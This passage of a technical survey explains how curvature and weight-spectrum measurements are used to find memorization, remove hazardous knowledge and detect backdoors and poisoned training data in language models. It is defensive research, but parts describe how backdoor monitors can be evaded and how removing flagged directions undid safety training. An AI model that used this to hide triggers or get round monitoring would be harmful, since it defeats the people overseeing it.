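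On the quadratic loss $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, which has curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. The weight shrinks only if this factor lies between $-1$ and 1, which requires $\lambda < 2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.01, $\lambda$ must be below 200. If the curvature is 190, the factor is $-0.9$, so the weight overshoots the minimum at every step but still converges. At 210 the factor is $-1.1$, and after 50 steps the weight has grown about 117-fold.

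*Neumann Optimizer* reported that the largest eigenvalue rose almost linearly during training. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues showed that, with gradient descent on the full training set, sharpness increased until it reached $2/\eta$, then hovered there. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods, although the quadratic calculation suggests that training should diverge.

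Training survives because the curvature itself changes as the weights move. Let $S(\theta)$ be the sharpness, and suppose the weights oscillate by $\pm x$ along the sharpest direction around a slowly moving centre $\theta$. The oscillation adds $\tfrac12x^2S(\theta)$ to the average loss, so the centre follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\mathcal{L}-\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S .$$

The second term pushes the centre towards lower sharpness. If sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, the oscillation grows and the push gets stronger. Once sharpness falls below the limit, the oscillation dies down and sharpness can rise again. On average, then, $x^2$ takes the value that holds $S$ constant, $-2\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla S/\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2$. Substituting this gives

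$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\mathcal{L}+\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla S}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}\,\nabla S .$$

The centre moves downhill, but without the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness. In 2024 Cohen, Damian and others derived equations for this motion, which they call central flows, and reported that they closely predicted the long-run path of gradient descent on several kinds of network.

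Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, which they compare to Hooke's and Ohm's laws. The limit $2/\eta$ has no constant to fit, and the experiments used real networks, so it does well on the prediction test for full-batch training. Huang and Deng note that with random batches, sharpness usually levels off below this limit. An engineer who chooses the learning rate also sets a ceiling on sharpness, and doubling the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers that ceiling from 200 to 100. This matters for alignment only if sharpness can be used to learn something about which solution the network has found.

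### Do flat minima generalize better?

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flatter minima generalize better. New data shift the loss surface slightly. If the minimum moves by 0.1 along a direction with curvature 1, the loss at the old weights rises by only 0.005, but with curvature 200 it rises by 1. A PAC-Bayes bound makes this argument formal. It guarantees a lower test error the more one can randomly perturb the weights without raising the training loss.

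Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalizes. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged but can change the sharpness. For a single neuron with output $v\max(0,wx)$, trained on the example $x=1$, $y=1$ with squared loss $\tfrac12(vw-1)^2$, the sharpness at any minimum with positive weights is $v^2+w^2$. This is 2 for $v=w=1$ and 100.01 for $w=10$, $v=0.1$, yet the two networks give the same output for every input.

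Gradient descent does not reach every rescaled copy. At a learning rate of 0.1 the ceiling on sharpness is 20, so training could not settle at the second solution. But sharpness is still not a fair way to compare solutions below the ceiling.

Huang and Deng prefer local entropy, which is high when a solution is surrounded by many others with low loss. They say it resolves the ambiguity, but that claim seems too strong for continuous weights, because rescaling also changes how many good solutions lie within a fixed distance. The idea is better supported for networks with discrete weights, where physicists found that the solutions accessible to training algorithms can form dense clusters.

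Huang and Deng also argue that the edge of stability supports the case for flatness, since random batches lead to flatter solutions than full-batch training at the same learning rate. This shows that batch noise is associated with flatness, but not that flatness causes better generalization. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a more direct test, because it trains the network to keep its loss low under small changes to the weights. It often improves test accuracy, though it may also alter training in other ways.

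Andriushchenko and colleagues tested in 2023 whether sharpness predicts generalization, using measures of sharpness that rescaling does not affect. In modern networks, sharpness correlated poorly with generalization and more closely with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper models did better on data unlike their training set. Low sharpness is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate on data like its training set, and weaker evidence that it will behave well on unfamiliar inputs.

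### Memorized text in the flat directions

The individual directions have proved more useful than the largest eigenvalue. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire used these directions to separate memorized text from general computation.

The Hessian is too large to store even for one weight matrix. A 4,000 by 11,000 matrix has 44 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has about $2\times10^{15}$ entries. Merullo and colleagues used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which also makes influence functions practical on large models. If $a$ is the input to a layer and $g$ the gradient at its output, the gradient of the weights for one token is $ga^\top$. K-FAC treats $a$ and $g$ as independent, so it needs only the matrices $\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ and $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, which together have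 137 million entries. Let $u_i$ be an eigenvector of the first with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ an eigenvector of the second with eigenvalue $\mu_j$. The weight change $u_iv_j^\top$ then has curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$.

Earlier work had associated memorized examples with high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues looked for them in the flattest directions. The difference comes from averaging over the data. Suppose 10,000 examples all have curvature 1 along a shared direction, and one memorized example among them has curvature 100 along a direction of its own. The average curvature is still 1 along the shared direction, but only 0.01 along the memorized example's direction.

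They estimated the curvature of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public, from about 20 million tokens. To find memorized passages, they gave the model 64 tokens of training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

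They then edited three layers, keeping the sharpest directions that together held 60% of the total curvature and deleting the rest. They compared this with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove, and with removing the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which doesn't use curvature.

| OLMo-2 7B | Held-out training text recited exactly | Famous quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
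|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit removed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet, which had not trained on them. The curvature edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity by 20%. The singular-value edit did about as well without any curvature measurements, though on a 1-billion-parameter model it left 39.6% of the quotations intact, compared with 27.7% for the curvature edit.

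The edit also impaired abilities other than recitation. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions with the source text supplied. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions that required recalling facts, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, with a 78% drop on questions about who runs which company. Flat directions therefore seem to hold whatever the model uses rarely or narrowly, including some useful abilities.

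In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, the edit cut recall of those wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The edited model gave the correct label for 66.5% of the same images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

A backdoor is another behaviour that ordinary inputs rarely activate. If the data used to estimate the curvature contain no triggers, a direction that matters only for inputs with the trigger will have almost no curvature, and the edit should delete it. Merullo and colleagues did not test this. An experimenter could plant a backdoor, apply the edit until the trigger stops working, and measure how much of its arithmetic ability the model has lost. The backdoor would survive if it shared its directions with common behaviour. Even if the edit removed it, it might return with further training, as Merullo and colleagues expect memorized text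 to do.

### Which layer and which data

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea on smaller networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions of the first layer, accuracy on real images stayed close to its maximum, but the network gave the assigned labels to fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, and no cutoff separated the two.

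In another experiment, 10% of the real images had wrong labels. Across the whole network, memorized and general information separated only when the curvature was estimated from correctly labelled images. When the estimate included the wrong labels, the separation remained only in some individual layers. This is a problem for anyone auditing a poisoned model, who may not know which data are clean.

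Their linear model shows how the edit can also delete part of a useful feature. The model has $d$ noise features and $m$ effective training examples. Fitting the noise features to mislabelled data adds an error proportional to about $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, with $\gamma=d/m$, as in double descent, and deleting those features removes the error. But in a spiked covariance model like this one, a useful feature stands out from the noise only if its variance exceeds $1+\sqrt{d/m}$, which is 1.5 for 1,000 noise features and 4,000 examples. A weaker feature merges into the bulk, so deleting the bulk also deletes part of the feature. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the separation may look very different in larger models.

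Audits of image generators usually measure curvature with respect to the image instead of the weights. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) reports that this curvature is often high even where the image is merely simple, so finding memorized regions requires subtracting a baseline. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), the curvatures on training and held-out images separate as a model starts to memorize. However, the measure does not reflect the number of copies of an individual image, and it peaks when memorization is already high.

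### Editing models along flat directions

Curvature can also help a developer change one behaviour while leaving others alone. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, used it to remove hazardous knowledge. Let $G$ be the curvature on text whose handling should stay the same, and $b$ the gradient of an objective that makes the hazardous answers less likely. A small weight change $\delta$ alters the model's predictions on the ordinary text by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$, measured as KL divergence. For a fixed amount of such change, the most effective edit is

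$$\delta \propto G^{-1}b .$$

For equal gradients, the edit moves 100 times as far along a direction that is 100 times flatter. *AI Engram* (2026) shows that, under K-FAC and a further simplifying assumption, removing a "memory trace" from a weight matrix is equivalent to one such edit.

McKinney and colleagues updated the chat model Zephyr-7B in eight steps, using K-FAC with corrected eigenvalues. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64.3% to 30.1% for biological weapons and from 44.7% to 27.7% for cyberattacks. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Two earlier methods, RMU and ELM, suppressed the hazardous answers about as well but changed the model's replies to ordinary instructions more. The average divergence per token was 0.029 for the curvature method, 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM.

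This comes closer to meeting the use test than any other Hessian work described here, because it reduced harmful outputs in a trained language model. But the developer needs examples of what to remove, so the method doesn't help find an unknown trigger. The edited model also produced gibberish on some harmless biology texts. Later fine-tuning weakened the edit, though adding the same weight change again often restored much of the effect.

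Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, confine the whole of fine-tuning to flat directions. They estimate the curvature once, from 256 examples of general text, then remove the sharpest directions from every weight update. If the remaining directions in layer $l$ have curvature at most $\kappa_l$, the predicted change on the general text is at most

$$\tfrac12\sum_l\kappa_l\,\lVert\Delta W_l\rVert^2 .$$

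Xiao and colleagues report that models learned mathematics and programming about as well as they did with other methods, and kept more of their general knowledge. The bound holds only where the quadratic and K-FAC approximations are accurate, and it covers only behaviour that the 256 examples elicit. For instance, a safety-trained model's refusals could still change if none of the examples contained a harmful request.

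## The spectra of trained weight matrices as a check on models

Measuring curvature requires data to run through the model, but someone who downloads a model may have only its weights. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that the eigenvalues of the weight matrices are enough to judge how well each layer was trained. They call the theory heavy-tailed self-regularization, and the open-source program WeightWatcher applies it.

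### From a weight matrix to an exponent

Let a layer's weights form an $m\times n$ matrix $W$ with $m\ge n$. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, so the $n$ eigenvalues of the correlation matrix $W^\top W/m$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a $784\times512$ layer with weights of variance 1, the eigenvalues lie between about 0.04 and 3.27.

Training moves the spectrum away from this shape. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) summarizes the six phases that Martin and Mahoney distinguish. The spectrum first looks random, then extends slightly past the noise edge, then develops separate outliers. Next the bulk starts to decay, and then the spectrum becomes heavy-tailed. In the last phase, rank collapse, the layer loses most of its information. Smaller batches usually move a layer further through these phases.

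In a heavy tail, the density of eigenvalues above some cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$ follows a power law, $\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$. The number of eigenvalues above a given size then falls as $\lambda^{-(\alpha-1)}$. If $\alpha=2$, eigenvalues ten times as large are ten times as rare, and if $\alpha=4$ they are a thousand times as rare. A lower $\alpha$ therefore means a heavier tail. The maximum-likelihood estimate from the $k$ eigenvalues above the cutoff is

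$$\alpha = 1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

Preen and Smith give the usual reading of the result:

| $\alpha$ of a layer | Reading |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Over-fitted, close to rank collapse |
| 2 to 4 | Well trained |
| Above 4 | Under-trained, close to random |

Other work, including *Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation* (2023), sets the upper limit at 6. A layer with $\alpha=5$ is therefore healthy by this convention but under-trained by the other.

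WeightWatcher also reports the largest eigenvalue and the stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. The log $\alpha$-norm, $\log\sum_i\lambda_i^{\alpha}$, combines the shape of the spectrum with its scale.

A heavy tail in a layer's spectrum does not prove that the layer has learned anything. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) points out that the tail could come from correlations among the weights or from a heavy-tailed distribution of individual weights. Shuffling the entries of the matrix would distinguish the two cases, because it destroys the correlations but keeps every weight.

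### Correlations across published models

The first evidence came from *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), which covers nearly 10,000 weight matrices from over 50 network designs, all in networks that other people had trained. In 70–80% of the fits, $\alpha$ lay between 2 and 4, and lower values were associated with better generalization. Another 10–20% fell below 2, which counts as over-fitted in the table above. Those layers belong to networks good enough to publish, so one layer with a low $\alpha$ is weak evidence of a problem.

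These comparisons are observational. Published networks differ in size, design, data and training, and any of these could affect both the spectrum and the accuracy.

### A controlled experiment with wrong labels

Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, varied one thing at a time. He trained a digit classifier with three hidden layers at 21 levels of label noise, from all labels correct to all labels random, with three runs per level. The tail index of one middle layer predicted test accuracy with $R^2=0.984$, where the prediction for each level came from a line fitted to the other 20. The best conventional measure, the overall size of one layer's weights, had an $R^2$ of 0.149.

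He then kept the labels correct and varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay over 180 configurations. The tail index reached only 0.167, slightly worse than the total size of the weights, at 0.219. All these networks scored between 91.1% and 98.6%, which leaves little variation to predict, but the index also failed on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged more widely, from 62.7% to 78.8%.

The first layer's spectrum suggests why wrong labels are easier to detect:

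| First layer of the digit classifier | Untrained | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |
| Eigenvalues above the noise edge | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail index | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The network trained on true labels has only 33 outlier directions out of 512 because those labels share a structure, while the one trained on shuffled labels has 389 because it has to memorize each label separately. Most of those 389 outliers are memorized noise, so counting outliers as signal would rank this useless network above the one trained on true labels.

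Checking $\alpha$ against the usual ranges doesn't identify the useless network either. Loftus used the Hill estimator, which in its standard form gives a value one lower than the exponent of the density. The shuffled-label network therefore has an $\alpha$ of 3.5 or 4.5, depending on the convention, and both values fall within the healthy range of 2 to 6.

The index works better when it is compared with that of reference networks. Loftus calibrated a detector on networks trained with known amounts of artificial noise, then applied it to CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators. It estimated a noise rate of about 9% to within 3 percentage points, and one of about 40% to within 9. Data poisoning is harder to detect because an attacker may alter only 1% of the examples, and consistent alterations give the network a simple rule to learn instead of hundreds of unrelated exceptions.

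### An explanation from marginal likelihood

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, with Mahoney among them, offer a statistical reason for the correlations. They treat the activations of the last hidden layer as fixed features and ask how probable the training labels would be if the final layer's weights were random. This is the marginal likelihood, the same quantity as the evidence for a minimum in the Bayesian account of SGD. Computing it normally requires the training data. But if the final weights are the smallest ones that fit the data exactly, they already contain the relevant information about the features. The negative log of the marginal likelihood then becomes, up to terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data,

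$$F=\tfrac12\Big(\lambda\,\overline{u}-\overline{\ln u}+\ln\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where the $u$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ for the final layer, bars denote averages over them, and $\lambda$ sets the assumed scale of the weights. Lower is better. Choosing the best $\lambda$ for each model, $1/\overline u$, leaves a constant plus half the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues over their geometric mean. For two eigenvalues of 1 and 9, the means are 5 and 3, which adds 0.26. Two equal eigenvalues add nothing.

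The formula thus favors an even spectrum, whereas the theory it is meant to support favors heavy tails. To connect the two, Wilson and colleagues assume a spectrum whose tail has the form $x^{c\kappa-1}e^{-\beta x}$, where $c$ depends on the matrix's shape. They prove that there is a best ratio $\kappa/\beta$, and that at this ratio $F$ falls as $\kappa$ rises. They describe a larger $\kappa$ as a heavier tail. At a fixed ratio, however, $\beta$ must rise with $\kappa$, which makes very large eigenvalues rarer. The theorem gives a reason to expect the spectrum's shape to carry information about quality, but no clear reason to expect heavier tails to be better.

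Their measurements are mixed. Across a large collection of image classifiers, the rank correlation between $F$ and accuracy was $-0.71$. There was no correlation for vision transformers or for networks with dropout before the last layer. For language models, the rank correlation was $-0.66$ across six Pythia models and $-0.77$ across six Qwen3.5 models. Random rankings of six models would give correlations at least this strong, positive or negative, about 18% and 10% of the time, respectively. The models in each family also differ in size, so parameter count might predict accuracy just as well.

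During the training of individual networks, the correlations with test loss were much higher, between 0.93 and 0.99. But Wilson and colleagues set $\lambda$ using the epoch with the lowest test error. For a spectrum of fixed shape, $F$ is lowest when the average eigenvalue equals $1/\lambda$, so their choice puts the minimum of $F$ at that epoch by construction. They acknowledge that there is still no way to derive $\lambda$ beforehand for image classifiers. Without one, nobody could use the method to decide when to stop training.

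### Privacy leaks and a Polish language model

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training set. The best attacks require training dozens of comparison models, so Preen and Smith asked whether the weight spectrum could serve as a quick substitute. They trained 44 plain layered networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a table of numerical data, then attacked each one using 64 comparison models.

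The rank correlation between stable rank and the attack's overall success was 0.87 on one data set and 0.60 on the other. For the gap between training and test accuracy, the usual warning sign, it was about 0.67 and 0.54. For $\alpha$ it was $-0.08$ and 0.61, so a rule for $\alpha$ learned on one data set would fail on the other. Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank mainly reflects the network's capacity, since larger matrices tend to have a higher stable rank.

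When the attacker's false-positive rate was limited to one in a thousand, $\alpha$ correlated negatively with leakage on both data sets ($-0.36$ and $-0.37$), so models with a lower $\alpha$ tended to leak more. A lower $\alpha$ is supposed to indicate better training, so a developer who selected models for a low $\alpha$ might also be selecting models that leak more private information.

Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, used WeightWatcher on checkpoints of a Polish language model with 11 billion parameters during preference training. They say it helped them find over-trained and under-trained layers and choose between checkpoints. They don't compare the result with a model chosen without the tool, so the report doesn't show whether using it led to a better model. The preference training targeted style and formatting rather than safety.

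### Objections and replies

Tail fits are sensitive to the choice of cutoff. When Loftus moved the cutoff between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the eigenvalues, the tail index of a typical trained layer ranged from 1.47 to 1.87. Small samples add to the uncertainty. The top tenth of 256 eigenvalues is only about 26 numbers. If they were independent draws, the standard error of $\alpha$ would be about $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt{26}$, or 0.6 at $\alpha=4$, the supposed border between healthy and under-trained layers. Loftus replies that a fixed cutoff still preserves the order of the networks, and his experiment confirms this for label noise. That supports comparing similar layers, but not judging a single layer by a fixed range.

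Differences between designs can also produce misleading correlations. Suppose lower $\alpha$ goes with higher accuracy among small networks and among large ones, but large networks have both higher $\alpha$ and higher accuracy. Pooling the two groups can then reverse the relationship, which is called Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney found this effect when they analysed the entries to a machine-learning contest. They address it by combining measures of shape, such as $\alpha$, with measures of scale, such as the size of the weights. Comparing models only within one family also helps, but the user then needs other suitable models from the same family.

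A third objection is that $\alpha$ may predict a model's quality, meaning its test performance, rather than generalization in the strict sense, meaning how far performance drops from training data to new data. Loftus cites later work by Martin and others in which $\alpha$ tracked quality instead of generalization. Quality is arguably more useful for choosing among published models, but neither measure is enough for alignment, because a model with a backdoor can have excellent test accuracy. No study described so far in this section measured $\alpha$ on such a model.

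### Watching the directions that fine-tuning added

Subtracting one model from another gives a more specific signal. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from a fine-tuned model and the public base model behind it. For each of two matrices per layer, they decompose the difference as

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top .$$

An input $a$ that matches the pattern $v_i$ pushes the layer's output along $u_i$, with a strength set by the singular value $\sigma_i$. A backdoor should stand out in the spectrum because each token's weight update is an output gradient times that token's input $a$, as in K-FAC. If a trigger produces nearly the same $a$ in every poisoned example, the updates accumulate in one term with a large $\sigma_i$, while updates from ordinary examples spread over many terms.

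Their monitor, WeightWatch (unrelated to WeightWatcher), takes the 20 leading vectors $u_i$ from each matrix. It records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each vector and the model's activations while the model handles normal traffic. It then flags any input whose similarity to a vector falls outside that vector's recorded range. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or have an example of it.

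The false-alarm rate has a simple bound. After $n-1$ normal inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low along a given direction is $2/n$, so for $t$ directions the total is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,160 monitored directions, since the method skips the last three layers. After 45,000 inputs the bound is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%:

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered prompts flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary chats |
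|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, two trigger types | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The range of 93% to 100% in Zhong and Raghunathan's summary leaves out the second row. They attribute the result in that row to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that also occurred in the normal traffic. This overlap explains only part of the failure, because when they repeated the attack with nonsense words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts and only 70% of completed replies. Detection also depends on how the backdoor was trained. In an earlier version of the full fine-tuning experiments, with poorer training data, the monitor caught 38%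 to 82% of triggered prompts.

When triggers are rare, most flags can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If ten of a million prompts contain a trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, a reviewer has to find ten real cases among about 5,000 false ones. The monitor widens its range after every flag, which lowers the false-alarm rate over time but may also let the same trigger through the second time it is used.

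Zhong and Raghunathan say the method is also not adversarially robust, since an attacker could reorder the model's hidden dimensions so that subtracting the base model's weights gives nonsense. They add that the unusually large difference would look suspicious. The method can't find anything that was already in the base model.

The method has uses beyond backdoors. On three models trained to forget a topic or suppress harmful content, it flagged 36% to 95% of prompts about that material. Removing the flagged directions can also undo the training. On one safety-trained model, removing them and adding a short prompt prefix raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 82%.

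This is a working detector for hidden triggers in language models, so it passes the use test, but it relies little on random matrix theory. Zhong and Raghunathan chose the number 20 by experiment rather than by calculating which singular values stand out from noise.

No one seems to have published an independent test of the monitor's detection rates. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also uses the singular vectors, but judges whether a model contains a backdoor by translating them into the words they make more likely. It leaves the monitor out of its comparison because the monitor scores inputs rather than models.

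### Screening adapters without running them

Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters, small files containing only a low-rank change to a public model's weights. A repository with thousands of adapters would benefit from a test for backdoors that needs no inputs. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, including the largest singular value and its share of the total. They fitted a classifier to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three small language models.

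The detector made no mistakes on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones per model. But 50 clean adapters are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 6%. The test attacks used only two triggers, both also in the calibration set, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't try to evade the detector.

A similar detector failed when the model changed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested for poisoned adapters by measuring how unevenly the size of the update varied across the model's parts. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, with a score of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the score fell to 0.65 because random differences between training runs were larger than the effect of the poison. On a small Llama model, the same statistic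 was near chance, but the average size of the update separated the groups perfectly. That test had three clean and three poisoned adapters, so a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in 20.

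## Finding poisoned training data with covariance spectra

Developers who train their own model usually have its training data, so they can try to remove the poisoned examples and retrain. One way to find those examples is to examine the covariance matrix of the model's hidden representations. Examples that share a trigger tend to have similar representations, which adds variance in one direction. Random matrix theory predicts how much poisoned data it takes for that direction to stand out from noise.

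### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Their attacker adds mislabelled images with a small visual mark to the training set. The trained network then classifies ordinary images correctly but puts marked ones in a class of the attacker's choice. The defender knows neither the mark nor the class, and proceeds as follows:

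1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, collect their representations from a late hidden layer, and subtract the average.
3. Find the top singular vector $v$ of the resulting matrix, which is the direction in which the representations vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its component along $v$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned.
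6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on what is left.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class (5% or 10%). In the 16 main runs, the backdoored networks assigned between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images to the attacker's class. The defence removed every poisoned image in nine runs and missed 57 of 250 in the worst. After retraining, the share of marked images assigned to the attacker's class was always within one percentage point of the share for a network trained only on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%.

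The same procedure failed on the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues explain that the mark predicts the label so well that training amplifies it in the hidden layers. The defence therefore depends on feature learning, since training in the lazy regime would not amplify the mark.

### When a shift becomes visible

Suppose that poisoned examples make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of one label's data, and that their average representation differs from the clean average by a vector $\Delta$. If both groups vary around their averages with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the covariance matrix of the mixture is

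$$\sigma^2 I + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

This is a spiked covariance model with a single spike. The variance is $\sigma^2(1+\theta)$ along $\Delta$ and $\sigma^2$ in all other directions, where

$$\theta = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The defender has only $N$ examples in $D$ dimensions. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, with $\gamma = D/N$, noise alone produces eigenvalues up to $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$. The spike produces an outlier above this edge only if $\theta > \sqrt\gamma$, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. The same threshold determined which useful features stood out in Bernstein and colleagues' linear model of memorization.

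Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved the threshold for data that need not be Gaussian and calculated the outlier's position. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, also gives the squared overlap between the top eigenvector $v$ and the true direction. Above the threshold, the two formulas are

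$$\lambda = \sigma^2(1+\theta)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\Big), \qquad \text{squared overlap} = \frac{1-\gamma/\theta^2}{1+\gamma/\theta}.$$

Multiplying out the first expression gives $\sigma^2(1+\gamma+\theta+\gamma/\theta)$, which is smallest at $\theta=\sqrt\gamma$, where it equals the edge of the noise bulk. As the spike weakens, the outlier therefore moves down until it merges with the bulk, where the overlap reaches zero. Below this threshold, the top eigenvector is unrelated to the poison, so scores based on it are useless for finding poisoned data.

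Nadler notes that statistical physicists had also derived these results, using the replica method from spin glass theory. They called the effect "retarded learning" because a model learns nothing about the direction until it has enough examples.

The transition is sharp only for infinite data, but the formulas work well at moderate sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, with two spikes for which the formulas predicted outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. The outliers appeared at 3.78 and 4.59. With 200 samples in 100 dimensions, they appeared at 3.55 and 4.66. Nadler shows that the top eigenvector of a finite sample can still abruptly stop aligning with the true direction when the largest noise eigenvalue overtakes the one produced by the signal. The point where this happens varies from sample to sample.

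### The defender's statistical power

With 512 dimensions and 5,000 examples, $\sqrt\gamma = 0.32$. The table gives the shift between the poisoned and clean averages that the defender needs at two poisoning rates. Its last column uses the condition $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, which Tran and colleagues proved sufficient for separating almost all the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

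| Poisoned share | Shift at the threshold, $\theta=0.32$ | Shift for $\theta=0.64$ | Shift that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (250 examples) | $2.6\sigma$ | $3.7\sigma$ | $11\sigma$ |
| 1% (50 examples) | $5.7\sigma$ | $8.0\sigma$ | $24\sigma$ |

The guarantee requires about four times the shift at the threshold, partly because it makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. For shifts between these two values, the defence works partially. At $\theta = 0.64$, twice the threshold, the outlier is at $1.90\sigma^2$, compared with a noise edge of $1.74\sigma^2$, and the squared overlap is 0.65. At 5% poisoning, the clean and poisoned averages are $\sqrt{0.65}\times3.7\sigma\approx3\sigma$ apart along the estimated direction. If the noise is Gaussian, removing the 375 examples with the highest scores misses about 60 of the 250 poisoned examples.

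A defense may work without removing every poisoned image. In the run where Tran and colleagues missed 57 poisoned images, the retrained network put only 2% of marked images in the attacker's class.

More data also helps, since the condition $\theta>\sqrt{D/N}$ is the same as $N > D/\theta^2$. For a shift of $4\sigma$ in 512 dimensions, the defender needs about 890 examples at 5% poisoning and 20,400 at 1%. The spike $\theta$ is nearly proportional to the poisoned share $\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the data needed.

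The calculation is less encouraging when the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the data set grows. With $m$ poisoned examples, the shift at the threshold is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma} \approx \frac{(DN)^{1/4}}{\sqrt m}.$$

For $m = 250$ and $D=512$, this rises from about 2.5 with 5,000 examples to 14 with 5 million. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Souly and colleagues reporting that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples. If so, a single test on a huge dataset has little power, and a defender would do better to test smaller groups in which the poison might make up a larger share.

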